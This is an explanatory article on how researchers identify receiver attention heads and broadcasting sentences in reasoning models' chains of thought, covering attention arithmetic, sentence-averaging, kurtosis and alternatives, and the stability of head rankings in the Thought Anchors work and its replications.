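# Receiver attention heads and sentence-level attention in reasoning models

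## What does it mean for a model to attend to its own reasoning?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it gives an answer. This chain of thought, or reasoning trace, can run to thousands of words of planning, arithmetic, doubt and rechecking. The model writes the trace piece by piece, and a mechanism called attention carries information from the earlier text to each new piece. Attention operates through many small units called attention heads. Each head assigns a numerical weight to every earlier position, so researchers can record how much weight a head gives to each part of the preceding text at any point in the trace.

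*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) recorded these weights while a reasoning model worked on difficult mathematics problems, and averaged them over pairs of sentences. A few sentences received attention from much of the text that followed, and some heads concentrated on such sentences far more than other heads did. The paper calls these heads receiver heads and the sentences broadcasting sentences. It finds receiver heads using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. The paper defines a thought anchor as a sentence with outsized influence on the rest of the trace or on the answer. A sentence can receive attention without having much influence, so it takes evidence to show that a broadcasting sentence is also a thought anchor.

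### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. It represents each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At first the vector represents only the token itself, but it gains information about the context as it passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream after any layer is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

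Reasoning models are transformers, and each transformer layer has two parts. A feed-forward network processes each position separately. The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel, and it is the only part that moves information from one position to another. *Thought Anchors* mainly studies DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 48 layers of 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads.

### How a head computes its weights

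*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer and the calculation inside its attention heads. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To calculate how strongly the current token should draw on an earlier one, the head takes the dot product of the current token's query and the earlier token's key, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. A large dot product means that the query and key match closely.

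With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. The product $QK^T$ holds the match score for every pair of positions. Division by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size would push the softmax into a region where learning stalls. The softmax then turns each row of scores into weights. For the token at position $i$ and an earlier token at position $j$, with scaled score $s_{ij}$, the weight is

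$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}}$$

The sum includes only positions up to $i$. A language model must not use text it hasn't written yet, so the head sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

All weights in a row are positive and add up to one. If a head scores three positions 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third score rises to 2, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first position loses more than a third of its weight even though its score hasn't changed. An attention weight is therefore a share, and a low weight may mean only that other positions scored high. The number of earlier positions sharing a token's attention also grows along a trace, from a few near the beginning to thousands near the end.

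Because a head's attention weights always add up to one, the head must distribute them even when nothing in the context matches its query well. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), an overview of the subject, describes heads in which certain positions, often the first position or a special token, receive attention from most of the others. It also describes heads, common in early layers, that attend mostly to the tokens just before the current one, and heads that link verbs to their subjects or pronouns to the nouns they stand for. Anyone who uses attention weights to find important sentences has to account for all of these patterns, because a position can receive attention for reasons that have little to do with the content of the reasoning.

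### What a head reads and what it writes

The weights are only half of what a head does. Elhage and colleagues break the rest into three steps. For each earlier token $j$, the head computes the value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ from the residual stream $x_j$. It then mixes the values according to the weights:

$$r_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j$$

Finally, the head multiplies the mixture $r_i$ by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the product to the residual stream at the current position. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them and in what form it writes the result.

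Which tokens a head attends to is separable from what it does with them. Elhage and colleagues show this with a thought experiment on a simplified model with one attention layer and no feed-forward networks. They run the model once, store every head's attention weights, and run it again with those weights fixed. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the tokens, and only the value and output matrices determine what each attended token contributes. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, meaning that they raised the probability that the attended token would come next. Other heads can use the tokens they attend to quite differently.

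An attention weight is therefore only one factor in what a head writes to the residual stream. A weight of 90 per cent on a token whose value vector is close to zero can change the stream less than a weight of 5 per cent on a token with a large value vector. Later layers may also not use what the head wrote, or may cancel it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons erase information that earlier layers had stored. The sentence scores used to identify receiver heads come from the attention weights alone and don't include the values or the output matrix.

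Models have many heads partly because each head takes a weighted average over positions, which blurs the information it combines. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged this loss of resolution and gave each layer several heads so that it could gather different information from different places at once. They also suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret. Individual heads in their translation models appeared to perform different tasks, many of them related to the grammar or meaning of the sentence. Researchers have since disputed how far attention weights explain a model's output.

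### Direct and indirect paths between sentences

A reasoning model runs this whole computation, called a forward pass, once for each token it writes. At the end of each pass, the model samples a token from the probabilities it has computed, appends it to the text and starts the next pass with the longer text as input. In a loose sense, the model rereads its own reasoning. The vectors at earlier tokens don't change, because no position can draw on later text, but which of them the heads weight heavily changes with each new position.

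Information from an early sentence can reach a late one by several routes. In the shortest, a head at a token in the late sentence gives weight to tokens in the early sentence and copies information from them. In a longer route, a head in a lower layer moves information from the early sentence into the residual stream of a middle sentence, and a head in a higher layer moves it from there to the late sentence. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and regard it as the main difference between models with one layer of attention and models with more. Through composition, the late tokens can carry information from the early sentence even if they give it no weight.

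In the remaining route, an early sentence changes which sentences the model writes next, and a late sentence builds on those. In one trace from *Thought Anchors*, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20, which is wrong because the first bit is a leading zero. In sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal and counting the bits from there. It converted the number to 419,430 over the following sentences, and in sentence 41 it calculated from that figure that the number has 19 bits. By then it needed only the decimal value and a formula, both of which were in more recent text. The model could have written sentence 41 without attending to sentence 13, though it might never have reached that point if it hadn't written sentence 13 first. In sentence 42, however, it recalled that the answer had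 earlier seemed to be 20 bits, and for this it had to get the old result from somewhere further back in the trace.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore distinguish the total effect of one sentence on another, which includes any influence that passes through the text between them, from the direct effect, and estimate each with a separate method. Attention weights are most relevant to direct effects. They can miss the influence of a sentence such as number 13 if that influence passes through the sentences it led to.

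### Why researchers work with sentences

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, has mostly studied single forward passes. A reasoning trace contains thousands of them, joined by random sampling. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, compares the chain of thought in a reasoning model to the internal activations in a single forward pass. On this view, the intermediate states that need explaining are pieces of text, and the researcher has to choose their size.

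A reasoning trace has too many tokens for a person to examine the attention between every pair. The 20 traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 4,208 tokens. At that length, each head has a matrix of about 18 million token pairs, and a little under 9 million remain after masking removes those in which a token would attend to a later one. Across 1,920 heads, that makes some 17 billion attention weights for one trace. The same traces averaged 144 sentences, which form only about 10,000 pairs of an earlier and a later sentence. A person can view a matrix of that size as an image and see where it is dark.

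Sentences also tend to match steps of reasoning. Bogdan and Macar's *Thought Anchors*, an online post adapted from the paper, argues that one sentence often puts forward a single proposition. The paper adds that sentence boundaries often coincide with the reasoning steps that a language model marks when asked to divide up a trace. Using paragraphs would reduce the numbers further, but a paragraph is more likely to combine several steps. If a paragraph contains a calculation, a doubt about the calculation and a new plan, a high score for the paragraph does not show which of them drew the attention.

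Sentences match reasoning steps only roughly, as the trace about the base-16 number shows. Sentence 18 is just "So, the number is:", and the expression that follows is sentence 19. Sentence 22 works out three powers of 16 in a row. Bogdan and Macar present the sentence as a reasonable starting point and expect that later work may find better ways to divide a chain of thought into steps.

Averaging over tokens also hides how attention is distributed between two sentences. The score for a pair of sentences is the mean weight over all pairs of tokens between them. Two sentences of 30 tokens each, roughly the average length in these traces, have 900 such pairs. If one token in the later sentence places 60 per cent of its attention on a single number in the earlier one, and all other weights between the two are zero, the mean is 0.6 divided by 900, or about 0.0007. The mean is exactly the same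 if every token in the later sentence spreads 2 per cent of its attention evenly over the earlier one, although the first pattern looks like the retrieval of a specific result and the second like a faint background. Averaging also lowers the weight on a crucial number much more when 29 ordinary words surround it than when it appears in a sentence of five.

Some researchers study attention between tokens rather than sentences. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* measures the average attention each token receives from later tokens, and reports that heads that attend over long distances reveal individual tokens with broad influence on later text. Heads that attend over short distances show a sawtooth pattern that follows phrases, which are often shorter than sentences. Token-level analysis keeps detail that sentence averages lose, but a single token is harder for a reader to understand and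 label than a sentence.

### Two questions about attention

Researchers study receiver heads to learn where attention goes in a reasoning trace and whether that attention affects what follows. They can determine where it goes from recorded attention weights, given a sound way to average and compare them, but they cannot establish its effect from the weights alone. Bogdan and colleagues treat heightened attention as a plausible means by which a sentence exerts influence, but note that the weights do not necessarily imply a causal link. To test for one, researchers have to change the model or its text and observe the effect.

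Ablation is a common intervention in which researchers disable part of a model, such as a group of attention heads, and measure how the output changes. A large change shows that the output depended on that part, but a small one may mean that the part did little or that other parts compensated.

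## How is attention between tokens turned into scores for sentences and heads?

Bogdan and colleagues average each head's matrix of token weights over sentences, then score each sentence by the attention it receives from later text. For each head, they measure how much a few sentences dominate these scores. The heads where a few sentences dominate most are the receiver heads, and a sentence's receiver-head score is its average score across those heads.

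MechanisticProbe, an earlier method that Yifan Hou and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to recover a reasoning tree from a model's attention patterns. The tree records which facts a conclusion depends on and how they combine. Hou and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2, which had to find the k-th smallest number in a list, and on LLaMA, which had to solve simple reasoning problems in ordinary language. Researchers know the correct tree for such tasks in advance and can compare it with the recovered one, but they have no such tree for a long trace on a hard mathematics problem. The receiver-head procedure doesn't need a known tree, but it produces only a single number for each sentence, with no record of which later sentences drew on that sentence.

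### From tokens to sentences

The procedure first splits the trace into sentences, which vary greatly in length. In the base-16 trace, sentence 1 is "Hmm, let's see." and sentence 67 has 37 words. Bogdan and colleagues focus on the part of each trace before the answer is settled, meaning before the point after which more than 98 per cent of resampled continuations give the same answer. That part contains 74 sentences in the base-16 trace.

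Scoring whole sentences assumes that the tokens within a sentence attract similar amounts of later attention. The researchers who developed the method acknowledge this assumption. Some of their results support it, since the attention a token received was more like that received by other tokens in its sentence than by tokens in other sentences, but they have not reported a formal test.

The next step is to average the token weights for each pair of sentences. For one head, take a later sentence $t$ with $|t|$ tokens and an earlier sentence $s$ with $|s|$ tokens. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, the entry for the pair in the sentence attention matrix is

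$$M_{ts}=\frac{1}{|t|\,|s|}\sum_{i\in t}\sum_{j\in s}A_{ij}$$

Dividing by $|t|$ gives the average share of attention that a token in the later sentence gives to the whole earlier sentence. Dividing this share by $|s|$ gives the attention per token of the earlier sentence, so the result depends on that sentence's length.

Suppose one sentence has 4 tokens and another has 20. In each, one token receives an attention weight of 0.2 from every later token, and the other tokens receive none. Summing the weights over each sentence gives both a score of 0.2. Averaging them gives the short sentence 0.2/4 = 0.05 and the long one 0.2/20 = 0.01, so the short sentence scores five times as high even though both receive the same share of later tokens' attention.

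Summing attention over a sentence's tokens favors longer sentences. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, a 20-token sentence gets five times as much as a 4-token sentence, although their means are equal. The mean is therefore fairer for comparing sentences when attention covers whole sentences, and the sum is fairer when attention falls on one token in each, such as a result or a full stop.

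The choice could affect comparisons between kinds of sentence, since a remark such as "Let me check that." is much shorter than the line that works out three powers of 16. Calculating the scores both ways would show how much of any difference between remarks and calculations is due to length.

### Attention from later sentences

In the sentence attention matrix, each row belongs to the sentence that is attending and each column to the sentence that receives the attention. A sentence that much of the later text attends to appears as a dark vertical stripe below the diagonal. The vertical attention score measures the strength of that stripe by averaging the column. In a trace of $N$ sentences, the score of sentence $s$ is

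$$V_s=\frac{1}{N-s-k+1}\sum_{t=s+k}^{N}M_{ts}$$

where $k$ is the smallest distance between two sentences that the average includes. Every later sentence counts equally, so "Hmm, let's see." would contribute as much to the scores of earlier sentences as a sentence of 37 words.

The average leaves out nearby sentences because many heads attend mainly to recent text, whatever it contains. In an extreme case, a head might link each sentence only to the one before it, always with the same weight. If nearby sentences were included, sentence 1 in a trace of 100 sentences would receive attention from only one of the 99 sentences after it. Sentence 99 would receive the same attention from sentence 100, the only sentence after it, so its average would be 99 times as high. The kurtosis of the head's scores would be about 45.5, and the head could be mistaken for a receiver head. Leaving out nearby sentences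 makes all its scores zero.

*Thought Anchors* gives two inconsistent descriptions of the cutoff. The main text describes an average over pairs of sentences at least four apart, so $k=4$. An appendix instead describes omitting the four entries immediately below the diagonal. Those entries are for the sentences one to four places later, so the average would start at the fifth and $k$ would be 5. The descriptions would agree if the four omitted entries included the diagonal entry, which is a sentence's attention to itself, but the appendix places all four below the diagonal.

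The choice between $k=4$ and $k=5$ makes a negligible difference for most sentences. In a trace of 144 sentences, the score of sentence 20 averages over 121 later sentences with $k=4$ and over 120 with $k=5$. The choice matters more near the end of the trace. If a sentence has only five others after it, its score is based on two of them with $k=4$ and on one with $k=5$. The last few sentences get no score, and the scores just before them are based on very little text, so a spike there may reflect one unusual later sentence.

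Any cutoff also removes some attention that matters to the reasoning. In sentence 29 of the base-16 trace, the model adds two products and gets 417,792, then adds the next product to this figure in sentence 30. Because the two sentences are adjacent, the vertical attention score of sentence 29 excludes any attention it receives from sentence 30. The result of a calculation step is often used in the next step, whereas a plan may stay relevant for dozens of sentences. The score measures long-range attention, so a low score doesn't show that the model didn't use a sentence.

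Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff does not fully remove the effect of distance, and that a sentence's score depends partly on its position in the trace.

### Kurtosis as a measure of concentration

Each head now has one vertical attention score for each sentence in a trace. The paper plots these scores for all 40 heads in layer 36 of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The line for head 6 has prominent spikes at a few sentences, and the paper highlights this head as a receiver head.

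To find such heads automatically, Bogdan and colleagues calculate the kurtosis of each list. If the list has $n$ scores with mean $\bar V$, its kurtosis is the fourth central moment divided by the square of the variance:

$$K=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_s (V_s-\bar V)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_s (V_s-\bar V)^2\right)^2}$$

Kurtosis raises deviations from the mean to the fourth power, so large deviations count much more than small ones. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Some software subtracts 3 so that a bell curve scores zero, which lowers every head's score by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

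The method uses kurtosis because it is the standard measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. The score is meant to be high for a head that focuses its attention on particular sentences, such as one that gives a lot of attention to one sentence out of 100 and none to the other 99.

For a smaller example, suppose one sentence out of ten has a score of 1 and the others have 0. The mean is 0.1, so the score of 1 deviates from it by 0.9 and each of the other scores by 0.1. The fourth central moment is (0.6561 + 9 × 0.0001)/10 = 0.0657. The variance is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01)/10 = 0.09, and its square is 0.0081. Dividing 0.0657 by 0.0081 gives a kurtosis of 8.1.

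More generally, if a proportion $p$ of the sentences share one high score and the rest share one low score, then

$$K=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-3$$

One spike among 100 sentences gives a kurtosis of 98, and five equal spikes give 18. Two equal spikes among ten sentences give 3.25, slightly above the value of 3 for a bell curve.

Under this formula, a list with a single spike has a kurtosis close to the number of sentences minus two, the maximum for a list of that length. A head that focuses on one sentence can therefore reach about 48 in a trace of 50 sentences and 198 in a trace of 200. This increase assumes that the number of spikes stays the same. If the number of spikes grows in proportion to the trace, from five in 100 sentences to ten in 200, kurtosis remains 18.

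Trace length is a particular problem for comparisons between models. *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026), a small replication, compared a reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a model trained to follow instructions. It used 100 solutions to arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K collection and did not match the lengths of the two models' traces. According to the write-up, some of the difference in kurtosis could come from trace length, and kurtosis also depends on how the software splits sentences. By the kurtosis formula, if one sentence out of 100 has a spike and the software cuts it into two pieces that both keep the high score, there are two spikes among 101 scores and kurtosis falls from 98 to about 49.

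Kurtosis is also higher for heads that concentrate on one sentence than for heads that concentrate on several. In a trace of 144 sentences, a head that concentrates on a single sentence scores about 142. A head that concentrates equally on twelve scores about 10, even if those twelve are the main turning points of the argument. If the single sentence contains a position that many heads attend to by default, the higher score is weak evidence of a role in reasoning.

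Kurtosis also does not depend on the absolute size of the spikes. Multiplying every score by the same number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves it unchanged. For example, a head might send 99 per cent of its attention to a special token in the prompt and most of the remaining 1 per cent to one sentence of the trace. Such a head can have a very high kurtosis while moving little information from that sentence to later text.

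Kurtosis depends on how high a spike is relative to the variation in the other scores. If 100 sentences have scores that follow a bell curve except for one spike, kurtosis is about 6 when the spike is five standard deviations above the average of the other scores and about 63 when it is 20 standard deviations above.

The formula also gives the same result for high and low outliers. If nine sentences out of ten receive the same attention and the tenth receives none, the kurtosis is again 8.1, even though the head isn't concentrating on any one sentence. Sentence scores can't fall below zero and most are already close to it, so low outliers probably account for few of the high kurtosis values. A plot of the scores, like the one for layer 36, would reveal such a case.

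Because the scores are means over tokens, differences in sentence length can also create spikes. If a head attends equally to one token in each of 100 sentences, and to no other tokens, every sentence receives the same total attention. But if 99 of the sentences have 20 tokens and one has 2, the short sentence scores ten times as high as the others. The kurtosis is then 98, the highest possible value, even though the head divides its attention equally between the sentences. Real traces contain sentences of many lengths, which would make the effect much weaker, but using the mean can still affect which heads, as well as which sentences, rank highly.

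### Choosing the heads and scoring the sentences

Each head has one kurtosis value per trace. Bogdan and colleagues average these values over their 20 traces and rank the heads by the result. Longer traces can influence this average more because they allow higher values, but all heads in a model are scored on the same traces, so no head ranks higher simply because its traces were longer. Taking the median across traces instead would limit the influence of a single extreme trace. The replication, *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models*, mentions this option but used the mean in its own experiment.

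The researcher then takes a set $H$ of heads from the top of the ranking and averages their vertical attention scores for each sentence. If $V_s^h$ is the score that sentence $s$ has in head $h$, its receiver-head score is

$$R_s=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}V_s^h$$

Broadcasting sentences are those for which this average is high.

Bogdan and colleagues select the heads with the highest kurtosis as receiver heads, without setting a cutoff value, and the number they select varies between analyses. They use the top 16 to compare kinds of sentence, the top 32 for the base-16 trace, and the top 64 to compare receiver-head scores with the results of resampling. For a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they compare kinds of sentence with 64 heads instead of 16 because this made the differences more pronounced. The same kinds of sentence scored highest either way, but choosing the number of heads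 for this reason makes the size of the differences in that model less informative.

*Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* instead counts a head as a receiver head if its mean kurtosis is above the 99th percentile for its own model. This gave 12 of 1,152 heads in the Qwen model and 3 of 272 in the Gemma model. The rule would select about 1 per cent of heads in any model, however its attention behaved. According to the write-up, it can show where in a model the most concentrated heads are, but not whether one model has more of them than another. Selecting a fixed number of heads, such as 16, has the same limitation. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the top-ranked heads form a stable and distinct group.

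The final average depends on the size of the spikes, although the choice of heads did not. Suppose that 16 heads all have a spike at the same sentence, with a vertical attention score of 0.05 in one head and 0.0005 in each of the other 15. The sentence's receiver-head score is about 0.0036, and 87 per cent of it comes from the one strong head. If that head's spike were at a different sentence from the other 15, that sentence would have by far the higher score. Rescaling each head's scores to a common range before averaging would weight all 16 equally, but would also amplify heads that give the trace hardly any attention.

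Researchers can also choose heads by how much attention they give to the text of interest. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), which studies how language models combine evidence from a series of letters, selects the small set of heads that accounts for 90 per cent of the attention to the letters in a set of training data. The paper argues that averaging over all heads would mix attention to the letters with attention that serves other functions. This method requires knowing beforehand which items matter. In a reasoning trace, the researcher is trying to find the important sentences, so Bogdan and colleagues look for heads that concentrate attention on any sentence.

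*Counting on Thinking* also selects heads on one set of data and evaluates them on another. Bogdan and colleagues rank heads by their kurtosis across all 20 traces and then examine the scores in the same traces. Heads picked for their spikes will show spikes in those traces, so their striking attention matrices are weak evidence that they would behave the same way on new problems. Reusing the traces is less of a concern when comparing plans with calculations, because the kurtosis formula doesn't depend on what kind of sentence receives the attention.

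### Other ways to measure concentration

Entropy is a common alternative to kurtosis. Anthropic's *headvis*, a tool for viewing attention heads, includes it among its metrics for each head. *Counting on Thinking* uses a normalised version that runs from 0, when all of a head's attention falls on one position, to 1, when it is uniform. The same calculation can be applied to sentences. Divide each vertical attention score by the total to get proportions $p_s$ that add up to one, and then calculate

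$$E=-\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_s p_s\ln p_s$$

where $n$ is again the number of scores. Low entropy means high concentration, so receiver heads would be the heads with the lowest values.

A simpler measure is the share of the total that goes to the highest-scoring sentence, or to the top five. The results of all three measures for some simple patterns are as follows.

| Pattern of vertical attention scores | Kurtosis | Normalised entropy | Share of top sentence |
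|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 spike among 10, the rest zero | 8.1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 equal spikes among 10, the rest zero | 3.25 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 1 spike among 100, the rest zero | 98 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 equal spikes among 100, the rest zero | 18 | 0.35 | 20% |
| 1 among 100 at ten times the level of the rest | 98 | 0.97 | 9% |
| 9 equal scores among 10, the last one zero | 8.1 | 0.95 | 11% |

Entropy would depend less on trace length than kurtosis does. A head that puts all its attention on one sentence has an entropy of 0 in a trace of any length, while its kurtosis rises from 8.1 with ten sentences to 98 with a hundred. The two measures can also rank patterns differently. Five spikes among 100 sentences are much more concentrated than two among ten by kurtosis, but slightly less concentrated by entropy.

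Kurtosis and entropy disagree most when attention has a spike on top of a steady background. If one sentence out of 100 receives ten times as much attention as each of the others, kurtosis is at its maximum of 98, while entropy is 0.97, close to its value for uniform attention. Both figures are reasonable, because the sentence stands out sharply but the other 99 together receive 91 per cent of the attention. Kurtosis suits a search for heads that distinguish a few sentences from the rest, whether or not those sentences receive most of the attention. Entropy would favour heads that give the rest of the trace almost no attention, and might miss a head whose spikes are clear but modest.

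The share of attention that goes to the top sentences is the easiest measure to interpret, but the researcher must decide how many sentences to include. A head that attends equally to five sentences and ignores the rest gets 20 per cent if only the top sentence is counted, but 100 per cent if the top five are, the same as a head that attends to just one. Counting the top five would suit a search for heads that pick out several turning points, which score lower on kurtosis. In short traces, however, even uniform attention gives the top five a high share, 25 per cent in a trace of 20 sentences against 5 per cent in a trace of 100. Counting a fixed fraction of the sentences, such as the top twentieth, would avoid that.

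Kurtosis, entropy and top shares do not change when every score in a head is multiplied by the same number, so none of them would exclude a head whose attention is nearly all outside the trace. Setting a minimum for attention to the trace's sentences before ranking the heads would exclude such heads under any of the three measures.

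## Are receiver heads a stable and distinct kind of head?

If receiver heads are a real group, the same heads should rank highly on new problems, and they should differ from other heads in more than degree. Bogdan and colleagues tested the stability of the ranking in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using their 20 traces on 10 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. There is less evidence that the top-ranked heads are distinct.

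### Stability across problems

When the problems were split into two halves, the heads' kurtosis values in one half correlated at .67 with their values in the other. A head that concentrates on a few sentences in one half therefore tends to do so in the other. Each half contains only ten traces, so its averages are noisier than those for the full set. The Spearman-Brown formula, the usual correction for this, gives a reliability of 2 × .67/1.67, or about .80, for averages over all 20 traces.

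A correlation across all 1,920 heads is only a rough guide to how stable the top of the ranking is. If kurtosis followed a bell curve in both halves, a correlation of .67 would mean that about four of the top 16 heads in one half were also in the top 16 in the other. By chance, the overlap would be about 0.1 heads. The real distribution has a long right tail, so the actual overlap could be quite different, and counting it would be more informative than the correlation. Bogdan and colleagues note that which heads narrow attention the most varies somewhat between responses. Their problems also all come from one collection, so it is unclear whether the same heads would rank highly on programming or legal questions.

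A stable ranking can also exist without distinct groups. Adults' heights are very stable, but no gap separates tall people from everyone else. Attention heads do show such a gap on at least one measure. In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) measured the share of attention that each head in the BLOOM language models gives to the first token. Most heads had a share near zero or above 0.8, with very few in between, so moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 would hardly change how heads are classified. For kurtosis, Bogdan and colleagues describe a right tail rather than a separate cluster. A tail has no natural starting point, which may be why their analyses use 16, 32 or 64 heads.

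### Agreement on sentences

If receiver heads detect important sentences, they should concentrate on the same ones. Bogdan and colleagues took the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis and correlated the vertical attention scores of each pair, separately for each trace. The average correlation was .60, compared with .45 among randomly selected heads.

The figure of .45 shows that much of the agreement among receiver heads is common to ordinary heads. If a single pattern accounted for all the agreement within each group, it would make up 60 per cent of the variance in a receiver head's scores and 45 per cent of the variance in an ordinary head's. Receiver heads follow the pattern more closely, but most of what they agree on can be seen without selecting heads.

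Sentence position probably explains some of this common pattern. Bogdan and colleagues describe two effects of position that would apply to many heads at once. Later sentences share attention with a larger number of earlier ones, which lowers their scores. If there are two broadcasting sentences by sentence 20, each might receive half of the attention from the next few sentences, but if there are ten by sentence 100, each might receive a tenth. Late sentences are also closer on average to the text that follows them, which raises their scores. The two effects may not cancel out. The researchers found no sign in exploratory analyses that position invalidated their results, but their only correction was to leave out nearby sentences.

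Differences in sentence length could have a similar effect. The common pattern might equally reflect real importance, if many heads attend to the same useful sentences and receiver heads do so most sharply. To separate these explanations, a researcher could predict each head's scores from sentence position and length, then correlate the residuals across heads. If the residuals were still correlated among receiver heads but not among ordinary heads, receiver heads would look much more like a distinct group.

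The comparison between .60 and .45 also depends on which heads were in the random group. High-kurtosis heads in this model are more common in late layers, while random heads can come from any layer. Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, and heads in neighbouring layers read similar ones, so they may agree for that reason alone. Choosing random heads from the same layers as the receiver heads would remove this difference. Bogdan and colleagues matched layers this way when they ablated heads.

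An average correlation of .60 could also arise in different ways. In a trace of 144 sentences, two heads that each have a single spike correlate perfectly if the spikes fall on the same sentence and at about −0.01 if they don't. Sixteen such heads could average .60 if one large group spiked on the same sentence and a few others spiked elsewhere, which would suggest several kinds of receiver head. The average could also be .60 if all sixteen heads shared some spikes and differed on the rest, which would suggest a single kind with noise.

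### Position in the model

In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, kurtosis tends to rise with depth, and it rises steeply for some heads in the late layers. Bogdan and colleagues saw no such trend in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, although its kurtosis distribution also has a right tail. A later replication on legal reasoning found receiver heads in layers 19 to 31 of the same Llama model. The late-layer pattern may therefore depend on the task or on how the heads are selected, as well as on the model.

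*Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models*, the comparison on arithmetic word problems, found that the location of receiver heads also differs between models. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, kurtosis rose sharply in the second half of the network, and most of the 12 selected heads were close to the output. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, kurtosis peaked early and then stayed fairly low, and the three selected heads were mainly in early layers. The write-up suggests that moving information between sentences is most useful near the output, where it most directly affects the next token.

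These results are weak evidence about training for reasoning. Three heads are too few to establish where receiver heads tend to occur in Gemma. According to the write-up, trace length, sentence splitting and instruction training are all confounds. Gemma-3-4B-IT was instruction-trained, so any contrast with Qwen could reflect the kind of training each model received after pretraining. A base version of Gemma would have made a cleaner comparison.

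Even a base version of Gemma would differ from Qwen in design and training text. The Qwen model also has more than four times as many heads in a similar number of layers. This matters because one of the comparisons plots the highest kurtosis in each layer, and the maximum of a larger group tends to be higher even if the heads behave the same way. The difference in head count affects the height of the two curves more than their shape, so the late rise in Qwen is better supported than any claim that its heads are more concentrated overall.

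### Reasoning models and their base models

A better test of training's effect is to compare a reasoning model with its base model. Bogdan and colleagues gave traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to its base model, Qwen-14B, and recorded its attention. They selected the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis in each model, ranked the sentences by receiver-head score, and compared sentences of the same rank. The highest-ranked sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model.

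Both models processed the same text, so trace length and sentence splitting cannot explain this difference. The reasoning model's selected heads gave more attention to the top sentences than the other model's did, and less to lower-ranked ones, as one would expect if training had sharpened their focus.

The same comparison found no difference between R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. Bogdan and colleagues therefore call the conclusion "somewhat tenuous", but the introduction to *Thought Anchors* states more generally that reasoning models narrow attention more than base models do. Only one of the two model pairs showed the effect, so the general statement goes beyond the evidence.

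The Qwen result could also arise because the reasoning model wrote the traces, while the base model only read them. A model may attend less sharply to text in an unfamiliar style, even if its heads could work the same way on text it wrote. Testing both models on solutions written by people, or by a third model, would show whether the gap depends on who wrote the text.

Comparing the top 16 heads in each model also does not show whether training created any receiver heads. The ratio of 1.8 could arise if the same heads topped both rankings and their attention became more concentrated, or if training turned ordinary heads into receiver heads. Correlating each head's kurtosis before and after training would distinguish these cases, since the base and trained models have the same layers and heads.

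### Does training create new reasoning heads?

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for heads that become important during training for reasoning. They used circuit analysis, a method for finding the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour, and did not measure kurtosis or attention between sentences. A circuit is a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the feed-forward networks, the input and the output. An edge represents what one node adds to the residual stream that another later reads.

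The method needs two prompts, called clean and corrupted. For a reasoning model, the clean prompt contains a problem and the start of an answer in that model's style, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". The corrupted prompt contains an answer in the style of the baseline model, which is more like "We'll use Python to help us solve". For the baseline model, the two are swapped. The score of an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ is

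$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z_u-z'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial(\text{input of }v)}\right|_{z'+\frac{k}{m}(z-z')}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $L$ measures how far the model's predictions are from those on the clean prompt. The gradient measures how sensitive $L$ is to the input of $v$, averaged over $m$ steps between the corrupted and clean inputs, $z'$ and $z$. An edge scores highly if its source node's output differs between the two prompts and the predictions depend on that difference. Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges and then removed the weaker ones with a threshold. They call a head emergent if it belongs to the trained model's circuit but not to the baseline's.

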